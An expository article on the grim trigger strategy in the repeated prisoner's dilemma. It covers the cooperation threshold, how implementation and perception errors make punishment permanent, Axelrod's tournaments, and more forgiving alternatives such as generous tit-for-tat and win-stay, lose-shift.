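# Grim trigger strategies and how one error becomes permanent conflict between AI agents

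## How the threat of permanent punishment sustains cooperation

Grim trigger is a strategy for repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can react to earlier rounds. A player who uses it cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round, whatever the other players do. Economists use the strategy mainly to explain how self-interested parties, such as the few firms that share a market, can keep an agreement that no court will enforce. A computer program can follow it as easily as a person can, because the rule requires remembering only whether a defection has happened.

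### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The usual setting for grim trigger is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and neither can hold the other to a promise. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment on a game of this form in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997); the story of two arrested accomplices, each with a reason to confess against the other, came later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the following payoffs standard, with the row player's points listed first.

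| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the 5 points that tempt a player to defect on a cooperator, R for the 3-point reward each gets when both cooperate, P for the 1 point each gets when both defect, and S for the 0 points a lone cooperator gets.

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than steady cooperation, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

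Repetition helps only if the players cannot tell which round will be the last. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, a defection in round 100 has no later consequences, so both players defect there. What they do in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning depends on a known last round, so it does not apply if there is always some chance of another.

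The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future matters. It can represent either the weight a player gives the next round relative to the present one or the probability that there is a next round, and the arithmetic is the same either way. A point in the next round counts as δ, a point in the round after that as δ², and so on, so a steady income of x points per round is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1−δ). If δ is a probability, the game lasts two rounds on average when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9.

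### Origin and definition

John Nash described grim trigger in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. He noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, because if both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Two decades later, the economist James Friedman gave a general treatment in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). He used "supergame" to mean an infinite sequence of ordinary games, and proposed to analyze oligopoly, a market with few sellers, as one. As Fudenberg and Maskin describe Friedman's strategies in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), players keep to their arrangement until someone deviates, then play the equilibrium of the single-round game forever. In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, so the strategy is grim trigger.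 In the same 1971 paper, Friedman argued that the usual notions of "threat" make no sense in supergames, and offered a related concept, "temptation".

According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Steady cooperation is therefore only one of many equilibria, some of them much worse, and the theorem gives no reason to expect players to settle on it.

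Definitions of grim trigger differ on whether a player's own defection ends that player's cooperation. In Fudenberg and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma example it does, because both players defect once "someone" has deviated. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) defines the strategy by the opponent's defection alone. The two definitions produce identical play until someone defects, but the difference affects whether the punishment is believable.

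### The condition for cooperation

Suppose that one player uses grim trigger and the other is deciding whether to keep cooperating. Cooperation in every round brings R now and R in each later round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

A defection brings T now. From the next round on the first player defects, and the best the deviator can do is to defect too, for P each time:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ)

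Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2

Comparing the gain with the loss gives the same result. The deviator gains 2 extra points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, so the threat deters defection only if the later rounds together count for at least as much as the current one. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the threat no longer works.

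As long as both players have cooperated, the expected future is the same from every round. A player who has no reason to defect in the first round therefore has none in round 7 or round 70, so it is enough to check the first round.

### Why the punishment is credible

A threat deters only if its target believes the other side would carry it out. Punishing an offender usually hurts the punisher too, and a player who has suffered one defection might prefer to let it go. Game theorists therefore require subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it reaches only if somebody departs from the plan.

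Grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium if a defection by either player triggers the punishment and the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect in every remaining round, whatever anyone does. A player who cooperates then gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. Defecting is therefore the best reply for both the victim and the offender, so no further threat is needed to make them carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman claimed only that his strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although they are also subgame perfect.

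The version in which each player watches only the opponent fails that test. Suppose Ann defects once against Bob. He has not yet defected, so under her rule she cooperates in the next round, even though he is about to defect and she would do better to defect too. Bob may also do better by breaking his rule. If he forgives her, she keeps cooperating and he gets 3 points a round, whereas punishing her gets him 5 points once and 1 in every later round. This is the same calculation as in the previous section, and it favours forgiveness whenever δ is above 1/2.

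Even when the punishment is credible, both players would gain by dropping it together and starting again, but neither can do so alone. The punishment continues because each expects the other to keep defecting. If they expected to reconcile after every defection, the threat would be a weaker deterrent.

### Tit-for-tat needs more patient players

The best-known alternative is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Permanent defection earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so it no longer beats steady cooperation once δ reaches 1/2. But a player facing tit-for-tat can also defect, cooperate in the next round while the other player retaliates, and then defect again when the other player returns to cooperation. Repeating this yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1−δ²). Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ), which is at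 least as good only if 3(1+δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger can sustain cooperation but tit-for-tat cannot. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation earns 7.5 points. Defecting against a grim-trigger player earns only 6.5, while alternating between defection and cooperation against a tit-for-tat player earns about 7.8.

The main argument for grim trigger is that, within its assumptions, no other strategy deters defection better. A player can always secure at least 1 point a round by defecting, so no opponent can impose anything worse than permanent mutual defection. If that threat does not deter a player, no other threat in the game will. With these payoffs, no pair whose δ is below 1/2 can sustain steady cooperation, whatever strategies they use.

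Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is also less credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit-for-tat is generally not subgame perfect, because after a single defection between two tit-for-tat players, the victim would do better to keep cooperating. Retaliating starts an alternation of 5 and 0 points, which is worth less than an immediate return to 3 points a round if δ is above 2/3. So, except in the borderline case where δ is exactly 2/3, players patient enough for tit-for-tat to work would rather not retaliate.

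This assumes that players always make the moves they intend and never misread each other's moves. One error is enough to end cooperation. Tit-for-tat earned its reputation in tournaments, where other qualities matter.

### People against a grim-trigger robot

The condition δ ≥ 1/2 also assumes that a player knows the other's strategy. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, cooperating risks a payoff of 0 in the first round and is worthwhile only when δ ≥ 0.6. This makes low cooperation hard to interpret in experiments with pairs of people, since it may come from impatience, distrust or confusion.

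To remove distrust as a factor, Duffy and colleagues had subjects play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a program that used grim trigger. Subjects had the rule explained to them and had to pass a quiz on it before playing, and in every round they saw the move the program was about to make. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, so the threshold was again (120−75)/(120−30) = 1/2. Subjects also knew the probability of a further round. To earn the most on average, they had to cooperate throughout when that probability was above 1/2 and defect throughout when it was below.

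The participants were 100 students whom the researchers supervised over Zoom in 2020, 149 workers from the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 101 students who played longer games in the laboratory in 2025.

| | Students on Zoom | Mechanical Turk workers | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of continuation probabilities | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.85 |
| First-round cooperation at the lowest probability | 9.5% | 25.5% | 15.4% |
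| First-round cooperation at the highest probability | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Subjects who made the best choice every time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperated at least once after their own defection | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Did so in three or more games | 24% | 30% | 34% |

The prospect of punishment influenced people. Duffy and colleagues estimate that raising the continuation probability from 0.1 to 0.7 would increase cooperation between two inexperienced human players only from 45.5% to 56%. After 25 games, it would increase cooperation from 16% to 63%. Among the students on Zoom who played against the robot, cooperation rose from under 10% to 76%. The estimates for human pairs are extrapolated from other researchers' earlier experiments, but they fit the idea that a threat works better on someone who is sure it will be carried out.

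Cooperation rose gradually with the continuation probability, with no jump at one half. At 0.4, where defection was the better choice, more than half of the subjects in both original groups cooperated in the first round. At the highest probabilities, about a quarter defected immediately, giving up cooperation for the rest of the game in return for a single gain.

Many others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end, although the chance of another round never changed. In a game with a continuation probability of 0.85, one laboratory student cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, and nine rounds of mutual defection followed. The student earned 765 points, compared with the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

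It is stranger that more than half of each group went back to cooperating at least once after setting off the punishment. Returning to cooperation can make sense against tit-for-tat, which is one reason the researchers did not program their robot to play that way. Against grim trigger, it loses the player 15 points every time and cannot end the punishment. In the same fifteen-round game, another student first defected in round three and later went back to cooperating three separate times, for five rounds in all.

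In games that lasted beyond one round, such moves made up only 7.6% of choices among the students on Zoom, 11.5% among the Mechanical Turk workers and 5.7% in the laboratory. Some may have been accidental, or attempts to check whether the information on the screen was true. Accidents are a less likely explanation for people who made such moves in game after game. In the two original groups, subjects who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made the mistake in fewer games, which suggests inattention or a poor understanding of the rule. Practice helped somewhat, as the share of games with such a move fell between the first and second halves of the session from 8% to 4% among the students on Zoom and from 10% to 7% among the Mechanical Turk workers.

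## What one mistaken or misread move does

To see how a single error ends cooperation, suppose Ann and Bob both use the version of grim trigger in which a defection by either player sets off the punishment. In round 4, Ann means to cooperate but defects by accident, and both players see her move.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 a round | 3 a round |
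| 4 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | Defects | Defects | 1 a round | 1 a round |
| Total | | | 20 | 15 |

Without the slip, each would have scored 30 points. Neither wanted to stop cooperating, but nothing either of them does from round 5 onwards can restore cooperation. If Bob cooperates in round 7, Ann still defects in round 8, because her rule depends only on whether a defection has ever happened. Even if both cooperate by accident in the same round, they go back to defecting. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, which the players can enter but never leave. The rule takes no account of intentions, so it makes no difference that Ann may know her move was an accident and Bob may guess as much.

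### What a 1% error rate costs

Game theorists call such errors noise. Suppose each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both avoid an error in a given round with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the chance that cooperation ends in that round is 0.0199. The first error comes after about 50 rounds on average (1/0.0199), and more than half of all pairs have had one by round 35. The chance of getting through 200 rounds without an error is 0.9801²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

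While cooperation lasts, each player averages 2.99 points a round. Once it has ended, the average is

0.9801 × 1 + 0.0099 × 5 + 0.0099 × 0 + 0.0001 × 3 ≈ 1.03

Once both players have switched to permanent defection, each averages 1.03 points per round. This is slightly above the 1 point for mutual defection because players who mean to defect sometimes cooperate by accident. Every pair eventually reaches this state, so 1.03 is also the long-run average for the whole game. A lower error rate only delays the collapse. At an error rate of 0.1%, it comes after about 500 rounds.

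Players who discount the future care more about the early, cooperative rounds. Let V be the discounted average payoff per round, scaled so that steady cooperation without errors is worth 3. Then

V = (1−δ) × 2.99 + δ × (0.9801 × V + 0.0199 × 1.03)

At δ = 0.9 this gives 2.69, at δ = 0.99 it gives 1.69, and at δ = 0.999 it gives 1.12. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, derives the general result that as δ approaches 1, the value of grim trigger under noise falls to that of mutual defection. This happens because the chance of a collapse in each round stays the same while the rounds after the collapse count for more. More patient players are easier to deter, but they also lose more from an unnecessary permanent punishment.

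### Grim trigger is still an equilibrium

One might expect players to abandon a rule that performs this badly. Neither has a reason to do so alone. A player who defects on purpose raises the expected payoff of the current round from 2.99 to 4.94, a gain of 1.95. But the chance that cooperation survives the round drops from 0.9801 to 0.0099, since it now survives only if the intended defection misfires and the other player makes no error. From the next round on, being in the cooperative state is worth 1.96/(1 − 0.9801δ) points more than being in the punishment state. Defection therefore does not pay if

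1.95 ≤ δ × 0.9702 × 1.96/(1 − 0.9801δ)

which gives δ ≥ 0.511. Without errors the threshold was 0.50.

The threshold hardly changes because players near it look only a couple of rounds ahead, and an error is unlikely in that time. Players with δ = 0.99 easily satisfy the condition. Each makes the best choice in every round, given the other's rule, yet together they lose two-thirds of the gain cooperation could have brought over mutual defection.

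When errors are possible, it also matters which version of grim trigger the players use. If each player responds only to the opponent's moves, Ann should cooperate in round 5, even though Bob is punishing her. Without errors, this flaw does not matter as long as both players follow the rule, because the situation never comes up. As Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, if errors are possible after any pair of moves, every sequence of play has some chance of occurring. A rule that prescribes a bad move anywhere then lowers its user's average payoff, so the version based only on the opponent's moves is no longer an equilibrium.

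### When a player misreads a move

Ann's slip was an implementation error. She meant to make one move but made the other, and both players saw the result. In a perception error, a player sees a move that the other did not make. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, gives a Cold War example of each. The implementation error is the crash of an American B-52 carrying nuclear weapons near Thule Air Base in Greenland in January 1968, which briefly raised tensions with the Soviet Union. The perception error is the Soviet shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983, which killed all 269 people aboard. The airliner had strayed into prohibited airspace, and the Soviets later said it was on a spy mission.

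Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in round 4, but Bob misreads Ann's move as a defection. In round 5 he defects, as his rule requires, while Ann cooperates. From round 6 on, both defect.

| Round | What Ann believes happened | What Bob believes happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Both cooperated | Ann defected on him |
| 5 | Bob defected on her without cause | He punished her, and she cooperated |
| 6 onwards | She is punishing Bob | He is punishing Ann |

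Each believes the other defected first, and each has followed the rule correctly. After the implementation error, the two agreed on the facts, and Ann knew she had something to explain. Here neither knows a mistake was made. Ann has nothing to apologise for, and Bob would have to doubt what he saw before he could apologise.

Bob could discover the error by checking his points, since he earned 3 in round 4, not 0. In models of misperception, therefore, a player's points usually don't reveal such errors. Wolitzky describes the standard device, in which a player's points depend only on their own move and what they observe, and the payoff table shows averages. For example, a trader who receives spoiled goods loses money whether the supplier cheated or the goods spoiled in transit.

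People seem to react differently to the two sorts of error. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a move. Subjects knew this and saw the moves actually made. Where the payoffs made cooperation possible in equilibrium, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Knowing that a defection might be an accident, they often gave the partner the benefit of the doubt.

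In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) instead carried out every move as intended but added a random amount to each payoff, so subjects had to infer what the other player had done. Cooperation fell. Most subjects played tit-for-tat without the noise, but with it more always defected, and those who still responded to the other player's behaviour mostly used unforgiving rules such as grim trigger. Evans and Sesmero suggest that subjects feared missing a defection and also hoped their own would go unnoticed. The two experiments also differed in their payoffs and amounts of noise, so the type of error may not fully explain the contrast in results.

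### Why a player might ignore a bad sign

Misperception also weakens the threat of punishment. Economists call it private monitoring when each player has an unreliable view of the other's moves and does not know what the other has seen. A player who knows it may have misread a move has a reason not to punish.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, use an example of two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes to explain the problem. Each can send good fruit or bad fruit, which is cheaper, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. Only the recipient sees what arrives. If each trader is certain that the other sends good fruit, a trader who receives bad fruit must conclude that it spoiled. The other trader has probably received good fruit and is content, so it is better to do nothing than to start a quarrel by punishing them. But if bad fruit never has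 consequences, each trader can save money by sending it.

Making errors rarer does not help. As Wolitzky observes in *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), if each player is supposed to be certain that the other is cooperating, a deliberate defection is impossible, so a player who sees a defection will attribute it to error, however unlikely errors are. This argument assumes that the players' errors are independent. If the players tend to misread the same round in the same way, one who sees a defection can expect the other to have seen one too, and grim trigger can survive.

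In later rounds an apparent defection is more informative, though still ambiguous. Suppose that Bob has seen only cooperation until round 20, when he sees an apparent defection by Ann. He may have misread her move, or she may have misread his move in round 19 and begun to punish him. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, points out that each explanation requires exactly one error, so the two are about equally likely.

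Whether Bob should then punish depends on his patience. With δ = 0.9 and a 1% chance of misreading each move, he does better to ignore the bad sign and continue with grim trigger than to defect for good, as long as the chance that Ann is still cooperating is above about 7%. That chance is about 50% after a single bad sign, or 99% if the sign came in round 1. In the later rounds, punishing is better only if δ is below about 0.61. Patient players are therefore the least willing to carry out permanent punishment, even though the threat of it should deter them most easily.

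The solution is to keep real defection possible. Sekiguchi (1997) showed in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium if errors are rare enough and players are patient. Before the first round, each player chooses at random between grim trigger and permanent defection. At δ = 0.52 with 1% misreadings, the right mixture is about 92% grim trigger and 8% permanent defection. A player who sees a defection in round 1 can then be about 90% sure that it was real, and so has good reason to respond. Bhaskar and Obara (2000) extended the result to all prisoner's dilemma payoffs in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*. They also proved that when errors are independent, an equilibrium of this type must include some randomness of this kind.

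For more patient players, the construction also needs a technique that Bhaskar and Obara take from earlier work by Glenn Ellison. Players with δ = 0.9 can split the rounds into six separate games, with rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on forming the first game and rounds 2, 8, 14 and so on forming the second. Moves in each game are six rounds apart, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. A misreading then ends cooperation in only one of the six games.

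Without such a device, players can expect low payoffs. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, considered every equilibrium in which players who start defecting never cooperate again. If the players are patient enough, all of these equilibria give each player close to the minimum they could have secured alone, which is 1 point a round with Axelrod's payoffs.

According to Bhaskar and van Damme, other economists had shown that communication can restore cooperation in games without a fixed end, but it fails in their own two-period example. A complaint would tell both traders that something had gone wrong. Nobody complains, because a complaint would have to lead to a punishment that also hurts the trader who makes it, and that trader believes the partner is innocent.

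### Whether punishment has to be permanent

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) introduced punishments that end after a set time. It studies how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. Each firm secretly chooses how much to produce, and all of them see the market price. A low price may mean that someone produced too much, or only that demand was weak. In Levin's (2006) summary in *Repeated Games II*, the firms restrict output until the price falls below a set level. Then, for a fixed number of periods, they produce as much as they would without an agreement, before restricting output again.

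In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so bad luck causes every price war, and the firms know it. They have to fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. Unlike the fruit traders, they can all start fighting at the same time because they all see the same price. These wars keep the cartel from ever earning full monopoly profits. Levin notes that a longer price war deters cheating better but wastes more profit.

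The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. A defection still gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in each round of punishment, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it if δ + δ² ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9 the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, well above 1. One round would not be enough, since 0.9 is less than 1.

Now let both players make implementation errors 1% of the time. When a defection occurs, both defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation, whatever happened in between. They cooperate for about 50 rounds at a time, with two rounds of punishment after each stretch, so the long-run average is

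(50.25 × 2.99 + 2 × 1.03)/52.25 ≈ 2.91

compared with 1.03 under grim trigger. The advantage is smaller for players who discount heavily, but at δ = 0.9 the discounted average is still 2.93 against 2.69.

A defender of grim trigger can reply that less patient players may need a longer punishment. Without errors, the lowest discount factor at which each punishment length deters defection is as follows.

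| Length of punishment | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.62 |
| 3 rounds | 0.54 |
| 4 rounds | 0.52 |
| Permanent | 0.50 |

The reply is correct, but only players with δ very close to 1/2 need permanent punishment. A 1% error rate raises the two-round threshold only from 0.62 to about 0.64. Players with δ near 1/2 also lose the least from permanent punishment, because they care little about later rounds.

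Players can also keep permanent punishment but use it less often. Wolitzky analyses a "tolerant" grim trigger, in which the players consult a shared random draw after each defection and usually carry on cooperating. With Axelrod's payoffs, 1% errors and δ = 0.9, a 12% chance of permanent punishment is enough to deter deliberate defection. The average payoff is then 2.95, the most that any equilibrium can achieve if both players always intend the same move. To do better, the player whose move went wrong would have to compensate the other, so that the penalty is transferred between them instead of being lost to both.

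All these schemes rely on the players starting and ending the punishment together, and a perception error prevents that. Suppose again that Bob wrongly sees a defection in round 4, and that each player answers a defection with two rounds of punishment. Bob defects in rounds 5 and 6. Ann sees his defection in round 5 and defects in rounds 6 and 7. Bob cooperates again in round 7, sees Ann defect, and punishes her in rounds 8 and 9. Ann cooperates again in round 8, sees Bob defect, and punishes him in rounds 9 and 10, and the cycle continues. A chain like this, in which each punishment provokes another, is called an echo. Here each player scores 0, 1 and 5 points in some order every three rounds, an average of 2 per round, until another error interrupts the echo. The players can avoid this echo if each one, after starting to punish, continues until both have defected in the same two consecutive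 rounds. Bob's defection in round 5 then does not count, because Ann was still cooperating. Both defect in rounds 6 and 7 and return to cooperation in round 8.

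## Axelrod's tournaments and the strategies that forgive

The calculations so far mostly pair a strategy with a copy of itself. Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out which strategies do well against opponents that follow other rules.

### Grim trigger in the first tournament

Academics from five disciplines sent in 14 programs. Each played a 200-round game against every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. There was no noise. Two programs that cooperated throughout a game earned 600 points each, and two that defected throughout earned 200 each. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, which won with an average of 504 points a game.

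Axelrod calls a rule nice if it is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that the eight nice entries took the first eight places, and that no other entry averaged more than 401 points. One of the eight was grim trigger, entered under the name FRIEDMAN by James Friedman, who had analysed the strategy in a 1971 paper. It came seventh with 473 points. Axelrod describes it as the lowest-scoring nice rule, although his table lists DAVIS, another nice rule, slightly lower.

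Grim trigger and tit-for-tat scored exactly the same against the nice rules. They differed only against the other seven programs.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's score | Grim trigger's score |
|---|---|---|
| DOWNING | 597 | 207 |
| GRAASKAMP | 597 | 307 |
| FELD | 280 | 235 |
| TULLOCK | 279 | 263 |
| JOSS | 225 | 213 |
| Anonymous entry | 359 | 489 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 598 |

DOWNING did the most damage. It kept a running estimate of how likely its opponent was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, and chose the move that would score highest if the estimates were right. Its initial estimates were the same for both moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat retaliated, DOWNING's estimates changed, and the two cooperated from the fourth round on, each finishing 3 points short of the maximum. Grim trigger also retaliated, but it kept defecting whatever DOWNING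 did. Since DOWNING's moves could no longer change the response, defection was now its best reply.

Cooperation lasted longer against GRAASKAMP. A score of 307 is roughly what a player would earn from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation and 150 of mutual defection. Grim trigger did much better than tit-for-tat against RANDOM, because RANDOM cooperates equally often whatever the other player does, and a player loses points by trying to change that.

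Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving rule that defects only after two defections in a row, would have won. Axelrod calculated in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) that it would have averaged 532 points. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample program, but nobody entered it.

Grim trigger's low ranking depended partly on the payoffs. Axelrod noted that if mutual defection had paid 2 points instead of 1, FRIEDMAN would have beaten tit-for-tat. It spent many more rounds in mutual defection, so a higher payoff for those rounds would have helped it more. The result also depended on details of the other programs, whose code has not survived. When the mathematics blog Un peu de math rebuilt the tournament, grim trigger came sixth and tit-for-tat eighth.

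### How an echo locks in

Tit-for-tat had trouble with JOSS, which also copied its opponent's last move, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. In one of their games, two of these extra defections were enough to end cooperation.

| Rounds | What happened | JOSS's points | Tit-for-tat's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Both cooperated | 15 | 15 |
| 6 to 24 | They took turns defecting | 50 | 45 |
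| 25 to 200 | Both defected | 176 | 176 |
| Total | | 241 | 236 |

JOSS defected unprovoked in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated for that in round 8, and the two kept alternating defections. In round 25, when it was tit-for-tat's turn to defect, JOSS happened to make another unprovoked defection. After that, each program repeated the other's last defection in every round. Both therefore defected for the last 176 rounds, as two grim-trigger players would have, although neither program's rule calls for permanent punishment.

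JOSS won the game by 5 points, but both programs scored about 360 points less than they would have with steady cooperation. Axelrod thought many contestants had overlooked this kind of loss. They had considered that an opponent might punish a defection, but not that their own program would then retaliate.

### The second tournament

Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter the second tournament, which drew 62 programs from six countries. Games now varied in length, averaging 151 rounds, and players did not know when a game would end. Tit-for-tat won again with an average of 434.7 points, compared with the 453 that steady cooperation would have earned.

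Grim trigger came 52nd out of 63 rules, including RANDOM, with 380.5 points. It was the only nice rule in the bottom fifteen. One reason was TESTER, which defected in the first round to test its opponent's reaction. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat returned to cooperation and scored 452 against TESTER. Grim trigger kept defecting and scored 158, close to the 151 points for mutual defection throughout. Grim trigger also scored 205 points fewer than tit-for-tat did against TRANQUILIZER, which built up a long run of cooperation before trying an occasional defection.

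Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, but it came only 24th when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. Another entry, TESTER, defected every other round against opponents that did not retaliate. Because tit-for-two-tats never punishes single defections, TESTER could collect 5 and 3 points in turn, averaging 4 a round while tit-for-two-tats averaged 1.5. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) concluded that a successful rule should be somewhat forgiving but also quick to respond to a defection.

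The Fortran code for these entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues made it run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat, the original winner, won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had originally come third, won another 31%. It played much like tit-for-tat but had ways to escape both mutual defection and echoes.

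### Tit-for-tat under noise

In these tournaments, every defection was a program's real choice. With noise, tit-for-tat no longer needs an opponent like JOSS to start an echo. Suppose two tit-for-tat players make implementation errors 1% of the time. Between errors, they can be in one of three patterns:

- If both are cooperating, an error by either one starts an echo.
- If they are taking turns defecting, the next error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting.
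- If both are defecting, an accidental cooperation starts the echo again.

In the long run they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter defecting. Each of the four possible outcomes of a round is then equally common, and the average payoff is

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would average the same score. Rarer errors do not change this average, but the average takes longer to reach. Perception errors have the same effect, since a tit-for-tat player who misreads a move copies the wrong one.

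Tit-for-tat still does much better than grim trigger's long-run average of 1.03 points a round, because a second error can undo the first. Over 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.46 points a round, compared with about 1.51 for two grim-trigger players.

### Generous tit-for-tat

One remedy is to leave some defections unpunished. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation some fixed share of the time. Per Molander studied how large that share should be in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985). The standard formula, which also appears in Axelrod-Python's *Tournaments*, part of the documentation for a software library, is

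min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

Each term is a limit on the forgiveness rate q, above which an opponent gains by defecting. An opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T−R = 2 points, but loses R−S = 3 points in the next round if punished, which happens with probability 1−q. The expected loss covers the gain only if 3(1−q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. An opponent who defects in every round averages P + q(T−P) = 1 + 4q, which stays at or below the 3 points for mutual cooperation if q is at most 1/2, so the lower limit of 1/3 applies.

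At q = 1/3, defecting every other round earns an average of 3 points, the same as steady cooperation. At q = 1/2, it would earn 3.25. The formula also assumes very patient players. If each round counts only δ times as much as the one before, the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3. Below δ = 2/3, even ordinary tit-for-tat fails to deter defection.

Now suppose that two generous players meet and one defects by accident. The other retaliates with probability 2/3, the first retaliates for that with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of further defections is

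2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2

Each error leads to about three defections, including the error itself. A lone defection gives the pair 5 points instead of 6, which lowers each player's score by half a point on average. With about 0.02 errors per round, each player loses about 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03 points per round, so the long-run average is about 2.97.

In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which errors occurred and successful strategies spread. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation start among defectors, but generous tit-for-tat then replaced it. The order matters because a permanent defector earns 2.33 points a round against generous tit-for-tat and only 1 against tit-for-tat.

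### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

A player using contrite tit-for-tat forgives a defection only when its own earlier defection provoked it. If Ann defects by accident in round 4, Bob defects in round 5, as he would under ordinary tit-for-tat. Ann cooperates in rounds 5 and 6 instead of retaliating, so both are cooperating again by round 6. Over rounds 4 and 5, Ann scores 5 and then 0, while Bob scores 0 and then 5. They finish even, and together they lose only 2 points compared with uninterrupted cooperation.

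Contrition works here because both players saw Ann's defection. If Bob mistakenly thinks she defected, Ann has nothing to feel contrite about, so his retaliation looks unprovoked to her and she defects in round 6. Her defection looks unprovoked to Bob too, and the usual alternating retaliation follows.

Win-stay, lose-shift can repair both kinds of error. A player repeats the last move after scoring 5 or 3 points and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. When Ann defects by accident, she scores 5 and defects again, while Bob scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1, so both switch back to cooperation. If Bob instead misreads Ann's cooperation as a defection, he thinks he has scored 0 and defects in round 5. This has the same effect as an accidental defection by Bob, so the players recover in the same way.

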